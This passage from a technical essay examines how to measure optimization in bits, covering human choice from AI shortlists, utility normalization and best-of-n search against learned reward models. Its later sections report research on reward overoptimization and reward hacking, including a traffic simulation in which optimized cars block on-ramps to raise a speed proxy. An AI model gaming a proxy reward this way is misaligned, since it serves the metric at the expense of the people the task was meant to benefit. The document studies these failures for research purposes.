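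Applying the swap repeatedly leads to the paper's theorem on recovering the single best item, which applies when only the favorite has any value. The most helpful algorithm ranks the human's favorite first and everything else in the reverse of her order, so her second choice comes last. The least helpful algorithm keeps her order for everything else but puts her favorite last.

A small calculation with three items shows the size of the effect. The algorithm presents two of them, and both parties follow the Mallows model with φ = 1.

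| Who chooses | Chance of getting her favorite |
|---|---|
| She alone, or an AI with her ranking alone | 67% |
| Both, and the AI shares her ranking | 69% |
| Both, and the AI swaps her second and third choices | 74% |
| Both, and the AI ranks her favorite last | 25% |

The AI that shares her ranking usually shows her first and second choices, and she orders those two correctly only 73% of the time. The AI with the swap usually shows her first and third choices, which she orders correctly 84% of the time.

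This advantage depends on her second choice being worth little. In this example, if the third choice is worth nothing and the second is worth more than about 42% of the first, the AI that shares her ranking serves her better. In percentile bits, second place out of three equally likely items scores 0.58 and first scores 1.58, a ratio of 37%, so the swap would score slightly better, although nobody chose 37% as a judgment of what second place is worth. Song and colleagues find more generally that misalignment hurts when the human is very noisy or when the swapped items are both near the top of her list. With ten items and an algorithm that reverses only her bottom five, whether the misalignment helps depends on how accurate she and the algorithm are.

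The theorem also assumes that she sees the shortlist as an unordered set, which Song and colleagues think is almost certainly false in practice. People tend to favor whatever comes first. Donahue and colleagues examine the extreme case, in which the human treats the algorithm's ranking as the true one and adds her own noise to it. The pair then always does worse than the algorithm alone. In the three-item example with a shared ranking, her chance of getting her favorite falls from 69% to 55%. Numbering the shortlist from one to four could therefore undo the benefit of having a person choose.

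The benefit can also disappear if the AI is the better judge. If its φ rises to 1.15 in the same example, it finds her favorite 71% of the time alone. Letting her choose between its top two then very slightly hurts if it shares her ranking. Donahue and colleagues show that the range in which a more accurate algorithm gains from a human is much narrower than the range in which a more accurate human gains from an algorithm.

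The case that a misaligned shortlist can help rests on proofs and simulations. Song and colleagues use about 5,000 real sushi rankings in the part of their paper about serving many people with one menu, but they had to add the human errors themselves because they know of no dataset that cleanly separates differences in taste from mistakes.

### Three routes to work

In their opening example, which is small enough to score in full, Alice chooses among three routes that she truly ranks first, second and third. Nine times out of ten she gets the ranking right, and otherwise she mixes up the first two and takes the second. Google Maps then cuts the list to the first and third routes. She never confuses those, so she always takes her best route. The numbers are invented, and Google Maps always shows the same two routes.

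We can score the result under her true ordering, with each route equally likely by default. The best route scores log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, the second 0.58 and the third 0. She averages 0.9 × 1.58 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 1.48 bits alone and gets 1.58 with the shortlist, an improvement of 0.1 bits.

The method used for the logos splits the optimization between the search and her pick. The search's share is the difference between a blind choice from the shortlist and a random route, which averages 0.72 bits, and her pick's share is the rest.

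| Routes she sees | Average score | Search bits | Selection bits | Her share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1.48 | 0 | 0.76 | 100% |
| First and second | 1.48 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 53% |
| First and third | 1.58 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 92% |

A shortlist that follows her own ranking would show her first and second routes. This method would credit the AI with 0.36 search bits for that shortlist, even though it doesn't help her, because she still confuses the two routes one time in ten. A shortlist of her best and worst routes does help, because it makes her own judgment reliable, but the method credits her with that improvement. The AI gets only 0.07 bits, since a blind choice between those two routes is hardly better than a random one. One could instead start from what she would do alone and credit the AI with the whole tenth of a bit, but then the shares depend on whose contribution one counts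 first.

How much her choice adds also depends on which route Google Maps would have picked without her, which the example doesn't specify. She sees the same two routes and makes the same choice either way. If Google Maps ranks her best route above her worst, her choice adds nothing, because it could have sent her on the best route without asking. If it ranks her worst route first, it would have sent her that way every day, and her choice prevented that.

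We can also score the same mornings under her momentary ordering, the one she has in mind when she chooses. Alone, she always takes the route she ranks first at that moment and scores the full 1.58 bits. With the shortlist, the route she wants is missing one morning in ten and she takes the one that then looks second best, so her average drops to 1.48. The shortlist therefore lowers her average by a tenth of a bit under this ordering, though it raises it by the same amount under her true ordering.

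Calling the shortlist helpful therefore means treating that tenth morning as a mistake. This is reasonable for travel times, since Alice could check afterwards which route was faster. But suppose one route is quicker, the other runs along the river, and she has no settled view of how much the river is worth. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options she cannot compare will look irrational to an observer, because she may choose differently on different occasions. Alice's record would look the same, with nine mornings on the quicker route and one by the river, but she would have no true ordering for the shortlist to help her follow.

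## Attempts at a unit that works across orderings

The search bits and selection bits behind the café owner's logo share a unit, but their sum isn't the logo's score under any ordering. Information from independent events does add. Learning the results of a coin toss and an unrelated die roll gives 1 + 2.58 bits, whatever anyone wants the results for. In *Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 essay, Matt MacDermott and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel asked whether optimization could have a measure like the one Claude Shannon devised for information. They listed the properties such a measure should have and proved that very few measures have all of them.

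### Six requirements

Their measure takes in the default distribution, the distribution after a process has acted, and a utility function, and returns one number. It should meet six requirements:

- *Continuity.* Small changes in the inputs change the number only slightly.
- *Scaling.* Multiplying every utility by the same positive constant changes nothing.
- *Shifting.* Adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing.
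- *Zero.* A process that leaves expected utility where it was scores zero.
- *Monotonicity.* If one process reaches a higher expected utility than another, it scores higher.
- *Averaging.* A process that mixes two others at random scores the weighted average of their scores.

The scaling and shifting requirements exist because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. For example, utilities of 10, 9 and 0 express the same preferences as 20, 18 and 0. The use of an average comes from information theory, where the entropy of a random variable is the average information in its outcomes.

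The proof is short. Averaging forces the measure to give each outcome its own score and to report the average. The zero and monotonicity requirements then mean that average scores must rank all gambles exactly as average utilities do. By John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem on expected utility, two sets of numbers can do that only if one is the other multiplied by a positive constant and shifted. So each outcome's score is its utility in a new unit, and the zero requirement fixes the shift:

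score = a × (expected utility after the process − expected utility under the default),

where a is positive and may depend on the default distribution and the utility function. One could set a so that the difference between two particular outcomes counts as 1, for example.

Any measure that meets all six requirements is therefore the gain in expected utility, with the unit left open. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel had hoped for a measure that would teach them more than expected utility does. They treat the theorem as only moderately strong evidence that no such measure exists, because a clever choice of unit might still be interesting.

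Percentile bits meet three of the requirements. They use only the ranking, so scaling and shifting the utilities leaves them alone, and one can average them over outcomes. They fail the other three:

- Continuity fails when two outcomes swap places. If the second best of eight equally likely drafts improves by a hair and overtakes the best, its score jumps from 2 bits to 3.
- The zero requirement fails even after subtracting the score of a random draw. Suppose a process lands two standard deviations above the average or two below, with equal probability. The average stays at zero, but the process nets about 1.3 bits, because the high result earns 5.46 bits and the low one costs very little.
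- Monotonicity fails for the two assistants described earlier. With utilities of 10, 9 and 0 for the top three drafts, the erratic assistant averages 5 and the steady one 9, yet the erratic one scores more bits.

Whether these count as faults depends on what the number is for. A commenter on the essay imagines someone who wants money and can either take a menial job or rob a person at gunpoint and get away with it. If the job pays more, monotonicity requires it to score higher, although the robbery may be much harder to carry out. Someone replying agrees that one could reasonably measure difficulty, but suggests that people may want to credit only *useful* optimization.

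### Garrabrant's measure

*Optimisation Measures* sets out a proposal by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant that drops the averaging requirement. It uses displacement, though other measures of disturbance would also work. A process gets credit for the *least* displacement that would have reached an expected utility at least as high as the one it achieved, and none for any displacement beyond that. If the process lowers expected utility, it loses credit equal to the least displacement needed to get from where it ended back to an expected utility at least as high as the default's. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel prove that this measure meets the other five requirements.

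The writer who keeps one continuation out of four is a good test case. An ordering has no expected utility, so this calculation treats her normal scores as utilities. Raising the average of a bell curve from 0 to m standard deviations takes at least m²/(2 ln 2) bits of displacement, and shifting the whole curve without changing its shape achieves that minimum. Her pick raises the average by 1.03 standard deviations, so she gets 0.76 bits of credit.

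Her pick displaces the text by 0.92 bits, and about a sixth of that is wasted. Keeping the best of four raises the average, but it also reduces the standard deviation of the results from 1 to 0.70. This narrowing adds to the displacement without raising the average.

The same pick raises the average half as much under a second ordering that correlates 0.5 with hers. The credit depends on the square of that rise, so it falls to a quarter, or 0.19 bits.

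| Correlation with the writer's ordering | Displacement | Net percentile bits | Garrabrant's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 1.56 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

Garrabrant's credit can't exceed the displacement, but percentile bits exceed it in the first row. Suppose the writer's ordering gives equal weight to four unrelated qualities, say menace, pace, dialogue and humor. Each correlates 0.5 with her ordering, so the pick gets 0.5² × 0.76 = 0.19 bits under each, and the four credits add up to her 0.76. The net percentile bits under the four qualities would add up to 2.9, nearly twice her own score in that unit. Bits under different orderings add up in this special case only because the four qualities are parts of one ordering that she already holds.

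Without averaging, Garrabrant's measure can score a procedure but not a single result. If the writer chooses carefully half the time and at random otherwise, she scores 0.19 bits, which is less than half the 0.76 bits she would score by always choosing carefully. Even a full record of her picks can't be used to attribute those 0.19 bits to particular ones.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, later developed a related measure for a different purpose. It measures how much better than random guessing one can predict a system's behavior by assuming that it pursues a given utility function. For each level of success, they find the most random behavior that achieves it, then use whichever of these behaviors best predicts the system. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores about 0.28 bits, and one that always does so scores 1 bit. For a single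 decision, the score equals Garrabrant's credit with all options equally likely by default, except that a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit. The maximum score grows with the number of options, so two equally single-minded systems can have different scores.

The square in these calculations comes from the bell curve. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves a more general limit. If extreme rewards are about as rare as on a bell curve, or rarer, the gain in average reward grows no faster than the square root of the displacement, whatever the algorithm. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a similar limit for best-of-n.

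Garrabrant's measure does badly when a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest. In the example where a logo's value doubles each time its rarity quadruples, picking the best of four raises the average value by 1.66. Adding a one-in-a-million chance of a logo worth about 1.7 million, and otherwise leaving the default alone, would give the same increase with only about 0.00002 bits of displacement. The measure can credit her pick with at most that amount, so it counts nearly all of the pick's 0.92 bits as waste. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) identifies a related weakness in training, where a penalty on KL divergence can fail to protect against reward errors that are occasionally enormous.

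### A pick before or after the search

Garrabrant's measure also has a problem when two parties contribute. Suppose again that an AI filters 1,024 logos down to four and the owner picks one, and that the result is scored under a third ordering, the *target*, which might be her considered interests. Suppose also that the AI's ordering and her momentary preferences are independent of each other and each correlate 0.5 with the target.

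The four logos on the shortlist average 2.93 standard deviations above the mean under the AI's ordering, so they average half that, 1.46, under the target. Her pick adds half of 1.03, or 0.51. The chosen logo therefore averages 1.98 under the target, which corresponds to 2.83 bits.

Her share of those bits depends on whether her pick comes first or last. If it comes first, she gets 0.19 bits, the amount for picking from four unfiltered logos. If it comes last, the search gets the 1.55 bits it would produce alone, and she gets the remaining 1.28. Her pick raises the average by 0.51 standard deviations in both cases, but displacement grows with the square of the distance from the default, so each further step of the same size adds more bits than the one before.

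If the search raises the average by s and the pick raises it by t, the total credit depends on (s + t)² = s² + t² + 2st. The s² term gives the search its 1.55 bits, and the t² term gives the pick its 0.19. The difference comes from the 2st term, worth 1.09 bits, which exists only because both parties acted and goes entirely to whoever comes last.

| How the credit is divided | Search | Pick | Her share |
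|---|---|---|---|
| Pick counted first | 2.63 | 0.19 | 7% |
| Pick counted last | 1.55 | 1.28 | 45% |
| Average of the two | 2.09 | 0.73 | 26% |

The search comes first in practice, but that doesn't settle which figure to use for her contribution, because both are reasonable to want to know. She would have achieved 0.19 bits without the filter, and the pair would lose 1.28 bits without her pick. Adding up what would be lost without each party gives 3.91 bits, more than the pair achieved, while adding up what each would achieve alone gives only 1.74.

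The last row is the Shapley value. It averages each party's credit over every order in which the parties could join, so the credits add up to the total. With two parties, it splits the joint 1.09 bits equally between them. This is a fairness convention, and nothing about the logos requires it.

Her 26% is also exactly her share of the rise in the average target score (0.51 out of 1.98), because dividing the squares this way credits each party in proportion to how much it raises the average. If only a percentage is needed, it can be found without calculating bits by comparing gains in expected utility, as the theorem about the six requirements would suggest.

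This shortcut works because the two orderings are independent, so the pick raises the average by the same amount with or without the filter. If both orderings match the target, the pick adds 1.03 standard deviations before the search and only 0.32 after it, yet her credit rises from 0.76 bits to 1.42. Percentile bits avoid the problem in that case, since the pick counts for 1.56 bits either way, but only because they don't measure the shrinking gap between logos.

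*Optimisation Measures* leaves sequences as an open problem. Shannon required the information in two independent events to add up, and MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel suspect that optimization needs a similar rule, but they hadn't worked out how to state one. Garrabrant's measure would fail a rule of simple addition, because here independent contributions of 1.55 and 0.19 bits combine into 2.83 bits, not 1.74.

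### Utility as description length

In *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (johnswentworth, 2021), the alignment researcher John Wentworth links utility to bits more directly. An efficient code gives shorter descriptions to more probable outcomes. If a model assigns an outcome probability r, the best code for that model describes it in −log₂ r bits. If the model makes good outcomes probable by setting each probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of the outcome's utility, each extra unit of utility shortens the description by one bit. Maximizing expected utility is then the same as minimizing the expected length of the world's description in that code.

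Suppose the engineer's considered utilities for her four drafts are 3 for the apology, 2 for the plain answer, 1 for the defence and 0 for the official letter. The model gives them probabilities of 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15, and sending the apology instead of the letter saves 3 bits. This looks like the common unit we want, since it is in bits and reflects how much better one draft is than another.

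But utilities of 6, 4, 2 and 0 express the same preferences, and with those the apology saves 6 bits. Wentworth points out that every utility function corresponds to a family of models, one for each positive scaling factor. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, an earlier essay by MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, notes that a larger factor makes the probabilities more peaked. The number of bits therefore depends on a constant that the person's preferences don't determine. To compare the engineer's 3 bits with the AI's 6, somebody would first have to choose a constant for each of them, which is the original problem.

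MacDermott, Fox and colleagues avoid this in their measure by fitting the constant to the behavior. If the utilities were plugged in without fitting it, the mouse that always gets its cheese would score as more goal-directed towards *twice* the utility of cheese than towards the utility of cheese. With a fitted constant, doubling the utilities halves the constant, so the score stays the same.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) represents optimizing power by a number k but doesn't fix its unit. At k = 0 nothing changes, a higher k never lowers the expected value of the optimizer's target, and as k grows without limit that value approaches the best possible. These conditions would still hold if every k were replaced with k², so they don't establish that k = 2 means the same amount of power for two different optimizers.

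### The case for keeping to rankings

All of these proposals use utilities because rankings alone can't determine which of two gambles is better. For the same reason, the writer's ranking alone doesn't fully support even a figure like "the writer nets 1.56 bits per pick", which is an average. A ranking does support statements about medians. For example, half of the time the best of four continuations beats at least 84% of what the model produces.

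In *draft introduction to optimization*, Alex Altair argues that optimization doesn't need utilities. An agent needs them to choose between uncertain options, but not everything that optimizes is an agent. Altair imagines space probes landing on a cloudy planet full of craters. The probes roll downhill and cluster at the bottom, far from where an observer who couldn't see the craters would expect them. One can rank the positions by height and calculate how improbable the result was without deciding how much better one height is than another.

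Altair expects to rely more on the difference between two states' scores than on the score of a single state. Moving from the median to the 75th percentile gains 1 bit, and moving on to the 87.5th gains another. Such steps always add up along a single ordering. In the café logo example, the two steps follow different orderings, so there is no common scale on which to add them.

This defence works well for describing a single past result, such as where the owner's logo ranks. It helps less in deciding whether one *process* optimizes more than another. *Order-theoretic optimization* acknowledges that comparing the strength of optimization along two trajectories typically requires something beyond an ordering, such as a probability measure or even a utility function. Percentile bits add only a probability measure, the default distribution.

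### Comparing utilities between people

Economists and philosophers have long faced a similar problem. If Alice prefers coffee to tea and Bob prefers beer to vodka, their choices don't reveal whose preference is stronger, because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, study ways to put utilities on a common scale by making some statistical feature of those utilities equal for everyone. They want to give each person, or each moral theory that someone finds plausible, an *equal say*.

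The best-known method, the zero-one rule, sets everyone's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. It favors people who rate most options near one extreme or the other. Suppose one owner of the café finds half of all logos fine and half unacceptable, while a co-owner's opinions follow a bell curve that stretches three standard deviations either way. The rule gives the first owner's utilities a standard deviation of 0.5 and the co-owner's about 0.17, so the first owner has roughly three times the influence on a typical choice. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues tentatively prefer to give everyone's utilities the same variance, and prove that this method follows from natural ways of making "equal say" precise.

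Variance depends on which options one counts and how much weight each gets, so this method also needs something like a default distribution. Recalculating the scale for each new menu can lead to ranking A over B, B over C, and C over A. To avoid this, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use one fixed set of probabilities over all the options a person might face.

The theorem about the six requirements leaves the unit open. Variance normalization fixes it by setting a to 1 divided by the standard deviation of utility under the default. The score is then the gain in standard deviations, which is how the earlier comparison of logo values measured the owner's 10% share. Percentile bits give everybody the same whole distribution of scores, not just the same standard deviation, so the top 1% of outcomes starts at the same score for everybody, even if some people care little about the difference between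 outcomes.

The Borda count, which scores an option by how many others it beats, also uses only rankings, so neither it nor percentile bits can measure how much people care. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord, applies it to moral theories that only rank options, treating them rather like voters. The two methods can favor different options given the same rankings. Suppose one owner puts logo X ahead of 99.9% of logos and Y exactly in the middle, while the co-owner puts X ahead of 20% and Y ahead of 90%. Adding percentages, as a Borda count does, favors Y by 140 to 120. Adding percentile bits favors X by 10.3 to 4.3, because bits give far more weight to the very top of a ranking.

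No method is generally accepted. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an essay by a collaborator of Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, says that their search for a principled way to normalize each utility function separately failed in a certain sense. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open what a common scale is supposed to achieve. It could describe how strong people's preferences really are, stop a person with extremely strong preferences from outweighing everyone else, or help people reach a fair agreement when there is no fact to discover.

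A common scale could serve any of these aims for two café owners with different tastes, because each has a claim to an equal say. A reward model has no such claim. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, and it applies at least as well to a training objective. If the AI's ordering ranks long, official-sounding emails first, giving it the same variance as the engineer's preferences puts the two on one scale, but fairness doesn't require treating them equally.

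### Rarity and contribution

Bits under different orderings can be compared as measures of rarity. In the earlier example, the search achieved 6 bits under the training objective, and the engineer's selection achieved 2 bits under the engineer's momentary preferences. Chance would match the search's result one time in 64 and the selection's one time in four, so the search's result is rarer even though the two orderings reflect different goals.

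In an example from the comments on Wentworth's essay, a wall has ten rows of ten cubbyholes, and there are ten heavy rocks. One person wants the rocks in the bottom row, another in the left column, and a third in the top row. If every arrangement is equally likely by default, each of these results takes about 44 bits, even though filling the top row takes more work than filling the bottom one. Wentworth replies that lifting rocks uses energy that could have served other goals, so a full accounting would have to include the rest of the world.

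Treating the bits as contributions to one goal is a different claim, and the same wall is a counterexample. Suppose the first person fills the bottom row and the third then moves every rock to the top. Adding their bits gives 88, but the final arrangement is only a 44-bit result. If the goal is to have as many rocks as possible in the top row, the first person scores 44 bits for leaving the wall in the worst possible state.

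A price doesn't remove this difficulty. *A Mathematical Theory of Value* (2026) defines value relative to an agent's goal, as the rate at which the agent turns a scarce resource into progress towards that goal. It also develops a "cross-frame price" for dealings between agents with different goals. Such a price can help two agents trade, but the person who wants a full top row still gains nothing from a full bottom row.

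Counting each party's contribution requires choosing a target and scoring both parties by it. In the café example, the AI's search scores 6.19 bits on Garrabrant's measure under the AI's own ordering but only 1.55 bits under the target, because the two orderings have a correlation of 0.5. If the correlation were 0.2, the search would score 0.25 bits under the target. The conversion depends heavily on this correlation, which the example assumes and which someone would have to measure for a real reward model.

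## Best-of-n against a learned reward

The café example assumed that the AI's ordering had a correlation of 0.5 with the target all the way to the top of the ranking. In experiments with real reward models, the agreement often breaks down near the top. Most of these experiments use best-of-n, in which the system draws n replies, scores each with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. This works like the café search with the shortlist cut to one logo.

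### Fitting a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and a reply and returns a number. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines it so that, for a given prompt, replies with higher numbers are preferable. The model therefore ranks the replies to each prompt.

To fit the numbers to people's choices between pairs of replies, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of someone preferring reply a to reply b depends only on the gap between their scores:

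P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(a) − r(b)))).

Equal scores give each reply a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored reply a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The gaps therefore measure how reliably people prefer one reply to another, not how much better it is. If nearly everyone picks the version without a typo, the fitted gap is large even if nobody minds typos much.

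Best-of-n ignores the size of the gaps between scores, so it returns the same reply if the scores are stretched or squeezed without changing their order. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, points out that best-of-n uses the reward model "as a reranker rather than as a training objective". The other common use of a reward model is reinforcement learning, which changes the generator's weights so that it produces high-scoring replies more often.

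### Gold and proxy

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as n grows, using models from the GPT-3 family. Having people judge enough replies would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the higher-scoring reply as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these labels, picked the best of n replies by proxy score, and measured that reply's gold score.

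The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the displacement (measured in natural units, where one unit is 1.44 bits), the average gold gain from best-of-n followed

gold gain = d × (α − βd).

Here α is the initial slope and β controls the decline. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, a displacement of 8.5 bits. They then tested it up to n = 60,000, or 14.4 bits, and it still fitted. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores.

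Under the formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that d, where the displacement is four times as large. Displacement grows only with the logarithm of n, so the decline is slow. If the peak came at n = 100, the gold score would return to its starting level at about n = 5 million. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score declined less. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

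Reinforcement learning against the same proxies gave a different curve and needed far more displacement for the same gain. Some changes to a model add displacement without affecting either score, and Garrabrant's measure leaves out this kind of waste. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimize.

The experiment measures the gap between a proxy and the labels it learned from. The gold model was trained to predict paid raters' choices, so the experiment can't detect any gap between those labels and what people want.

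### One displacement, two scores

An invented example shows how the proxy and gold scores can diverge. Let u be a reply's percentile under the proxy, from 0 to 1, and let its gold score be u − u⁹⁹. The gold score rises with the proxy score up to about the 95th percentile, then falls to zero at the top. For best-of-n, the average of uᵏ is n/(n + k), so the average gold score is n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 99).

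| n | Displacement (bits) | Net percentile bits, proxy | Average gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 5.2 | 6.0 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 0.09 |

At n = 1,000, the search nets 9.4 bits under the proxy and about −1.3 bits under gold. Yet the proxy and gold scores correlate at 0.97 across ordinary replies. This reward model would pass almost any test on a random sample of replies, because it fails only in the top few percent, which ordinary sampling rarely produces but best-of-1,000 nearly always selects.

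The joint bell curve behind the earlier conversions can't produce this drop. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold score then rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score, equal to gold's share of the proxy's variance. If gold and noise vary equally, half of the winner's apparent advantage is luck. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual drop mainly to replies unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may always have been better in the training data, so the proxy keeps favoring length past the point where it helps.

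### How long a correlation can be trusted

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking in terms of this breakdown. A proxy must correlate with the true reward over the behavior of some base policy, such as a language model before optimization. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true aim was short commutes. The two were correlated under ordinary driving, but after optimization the automated cars blocked the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic moving fast while the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

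They ran a similar experiment with a language model, again using a large reward model as the true reward. Unrestrained reinforcement learning against the proxy lowered the true reward from 16.4 to 9.2. With a well-chosen penalty on divergence from the original model, the true reward instead rose slightly, to between 16.8 and 16.9.

Their main theorem turns a correlation r into a guarantee. With gains in standard deviations,

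true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The chi-squared divergence, χ², also measures how far the probabilities have moved, but it weights large changes much more heavily than KL divergence does. For best-of-n it is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). If the proxy's scores follow a bell curve and r is 0.9, the theorem guarantees a true gain of at least 0.59 at n = 4 and 0.71 at n = 10, but by n = 60 it guarantees nothing. The true gain may still be large at n = 60, but the correlation alone no longer implies it. A correlation measured on ordinary drafts can therefore support converting a writer's pick of one in four from one ordering to another, but it only weakly supports converting a search through 1,024 drafts.

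A fall isn't inevitable either. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists four patterns as n grows: the true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper also states a theorem that no true reward changes direction more than once, which is too general. In the invented example, adding u⁹⁹⁹⁹ to the gold score makes roughly the top one in 10,000 replies excellent again. The average then changes direction twice, climbing to 0.82, dropping to 0.18 at n = 1,000 and recovering to 0.91 at n = 100,000.

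The two papers also define reward hacking differently. Khalaf and colleagues count any decline past the peak, which starts at n = 11 in the original version of the example. Under the definition in *Correlated Proxies*, reward hacking starts at n = 100, when the result becomes worse than an unselected reply.

### Limits on the gain

The square-root limit on average reward has an exact form. If K is the displacement in natural units and the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The best choice of t gives

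gain ≤ σ√(2K).

For the best of 1,024 logos, this limit is 3.44 standard deviations. Best-of-n achieves 3.25, so a cleverer method with the same displacement could do only slightly better.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* extends the limit on the proxy gain to the gold gain. If the proxy is never wrong by more than ε on any reply, the gold gain is at most the proxy's limit plus an error term, which is 0.94ε at n = 4 and approaches 2ε as n grows. By the same reasoning, the gold gain can't fall short of the proxy gain by more than about 2ε. A small ε therefore rules out a collapse like the one in the table. For gold to keep falling while the proxy rises, the proxy's error on the chosen replies has to grow with n.

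The paper assumes such growth for reinforcement learning. If the proxy's overestimation increases in proportion to displacement, the limit becomes a square-root term minus a linear one. Gao and colleagues found that shape for best-of-n, but fitted a different curve to reinforcement learning. The two terms also measure displacement for different models, one optimized against the proxy and the other against gold.

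One remedy is *soft best-of-n*, which draws n replies and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(βr), where r is the proxy score. At β = 0 the pick ignores the score, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* bounds the regret, the shortfall from the best achievable true reward. For ordinary best-of-n with very large n, the bound depends on the proxy's largest error on any reply. For the soft version, it depends on an average that gives large errors extra weight, so one badly overrated reply does less damage. The soft bound also has an extra term, log(C)/β, where 1/C is the default probability of a truly best reply. Log C is therefore the percentile score of the best reply under gold, in natural units, and the term grows as the best replies get rarer. Soft best-of-n also uses the gaps between scores, so it needs more than a ranking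 of the replies.

In a small experiment with a 1-billion-parameter generator and another language model as judge, results got worse at large n when the reward model was weak, and smoothing reduced the decline.

### Experiments from 2026

The pattern persists with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the gold-and-proxy design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. To find out how high the gold score peaks, they varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 replies for each of 128 test prompts.

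The peak rose roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to that quantity, 500 times as much data would increase the gain by a factor of 1.4. For the smallest proxies, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well (explaining 99.0% of the variance, against 99.2%), but growth in proportion to the amount of data, or to its square root, fitted far worse.

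Their theory gives a reason. With M comparisons, and with p as the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt, the gold gain is at most

σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))).

Once the displacement K exceeds the logarithm, further search can't raise the limit, however good the algorithm. If p is 1% (an invented figure), 600 comparisons support 3.7 bits of displacement, about the best of 34 replies, and 300,000 comparisons support 12.6 bits, about the best of 16,000. The number of judgments people have supplied therefore limits the number of useful search bits.

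*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) studies questions with right and wrong answers. Best-of-n succeeds on these when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. Suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves, and wrong answers have a lower average but a wider spread. Right answers usually win when n is small. As n becomes large, the wider spread makes it likely that a wrong answer scores highest, and accuracy falls towards zero.

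The two maxima draw level at roughly

n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in spreads)²)).

If right answers average 1 point higher and the spreads are 1 and 1.5, that is about 7. If the second spread is 1.25 instead, it is about 3,000. Reward models are usually tested by how often they rank a pair correctly. That rate determines the change from n = 1 to n = 2 but is a poor guide to the tails. Scores from real reward models were consistent with this account.

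Combining several reward models helps, but *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that such ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

### The ordering a trained model follows

So far the reward model has selected outputs directly, and "the AI's ordering" has had an obvious meaning. The meaning is less obvious when reinforcement learning has changed the generator and nothing filters its output afterwards, because the phrase could refer to the training objective or to whatever ordering the trained model's behavior follows.

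In the ideal case, where training maximizes the reward minus a KL penalty and reaches the exact optimum, it multiplies each reply's probability by a factor that grows with the reply's reward. Ranking replies by this factor would then give the same order as ranking them by reward.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that a reward model can rank every pair of replies correctly and still train a language model arbitrarily slowly. This happens when the scores of likely replies are so close together that the training gradient is almost zero. A reward model that gets nearly every pair wrong can raise the true reward faster by clearly separating a few important replies. Two reward models with identical rankings can therefore produce different language models after the same amount of training.

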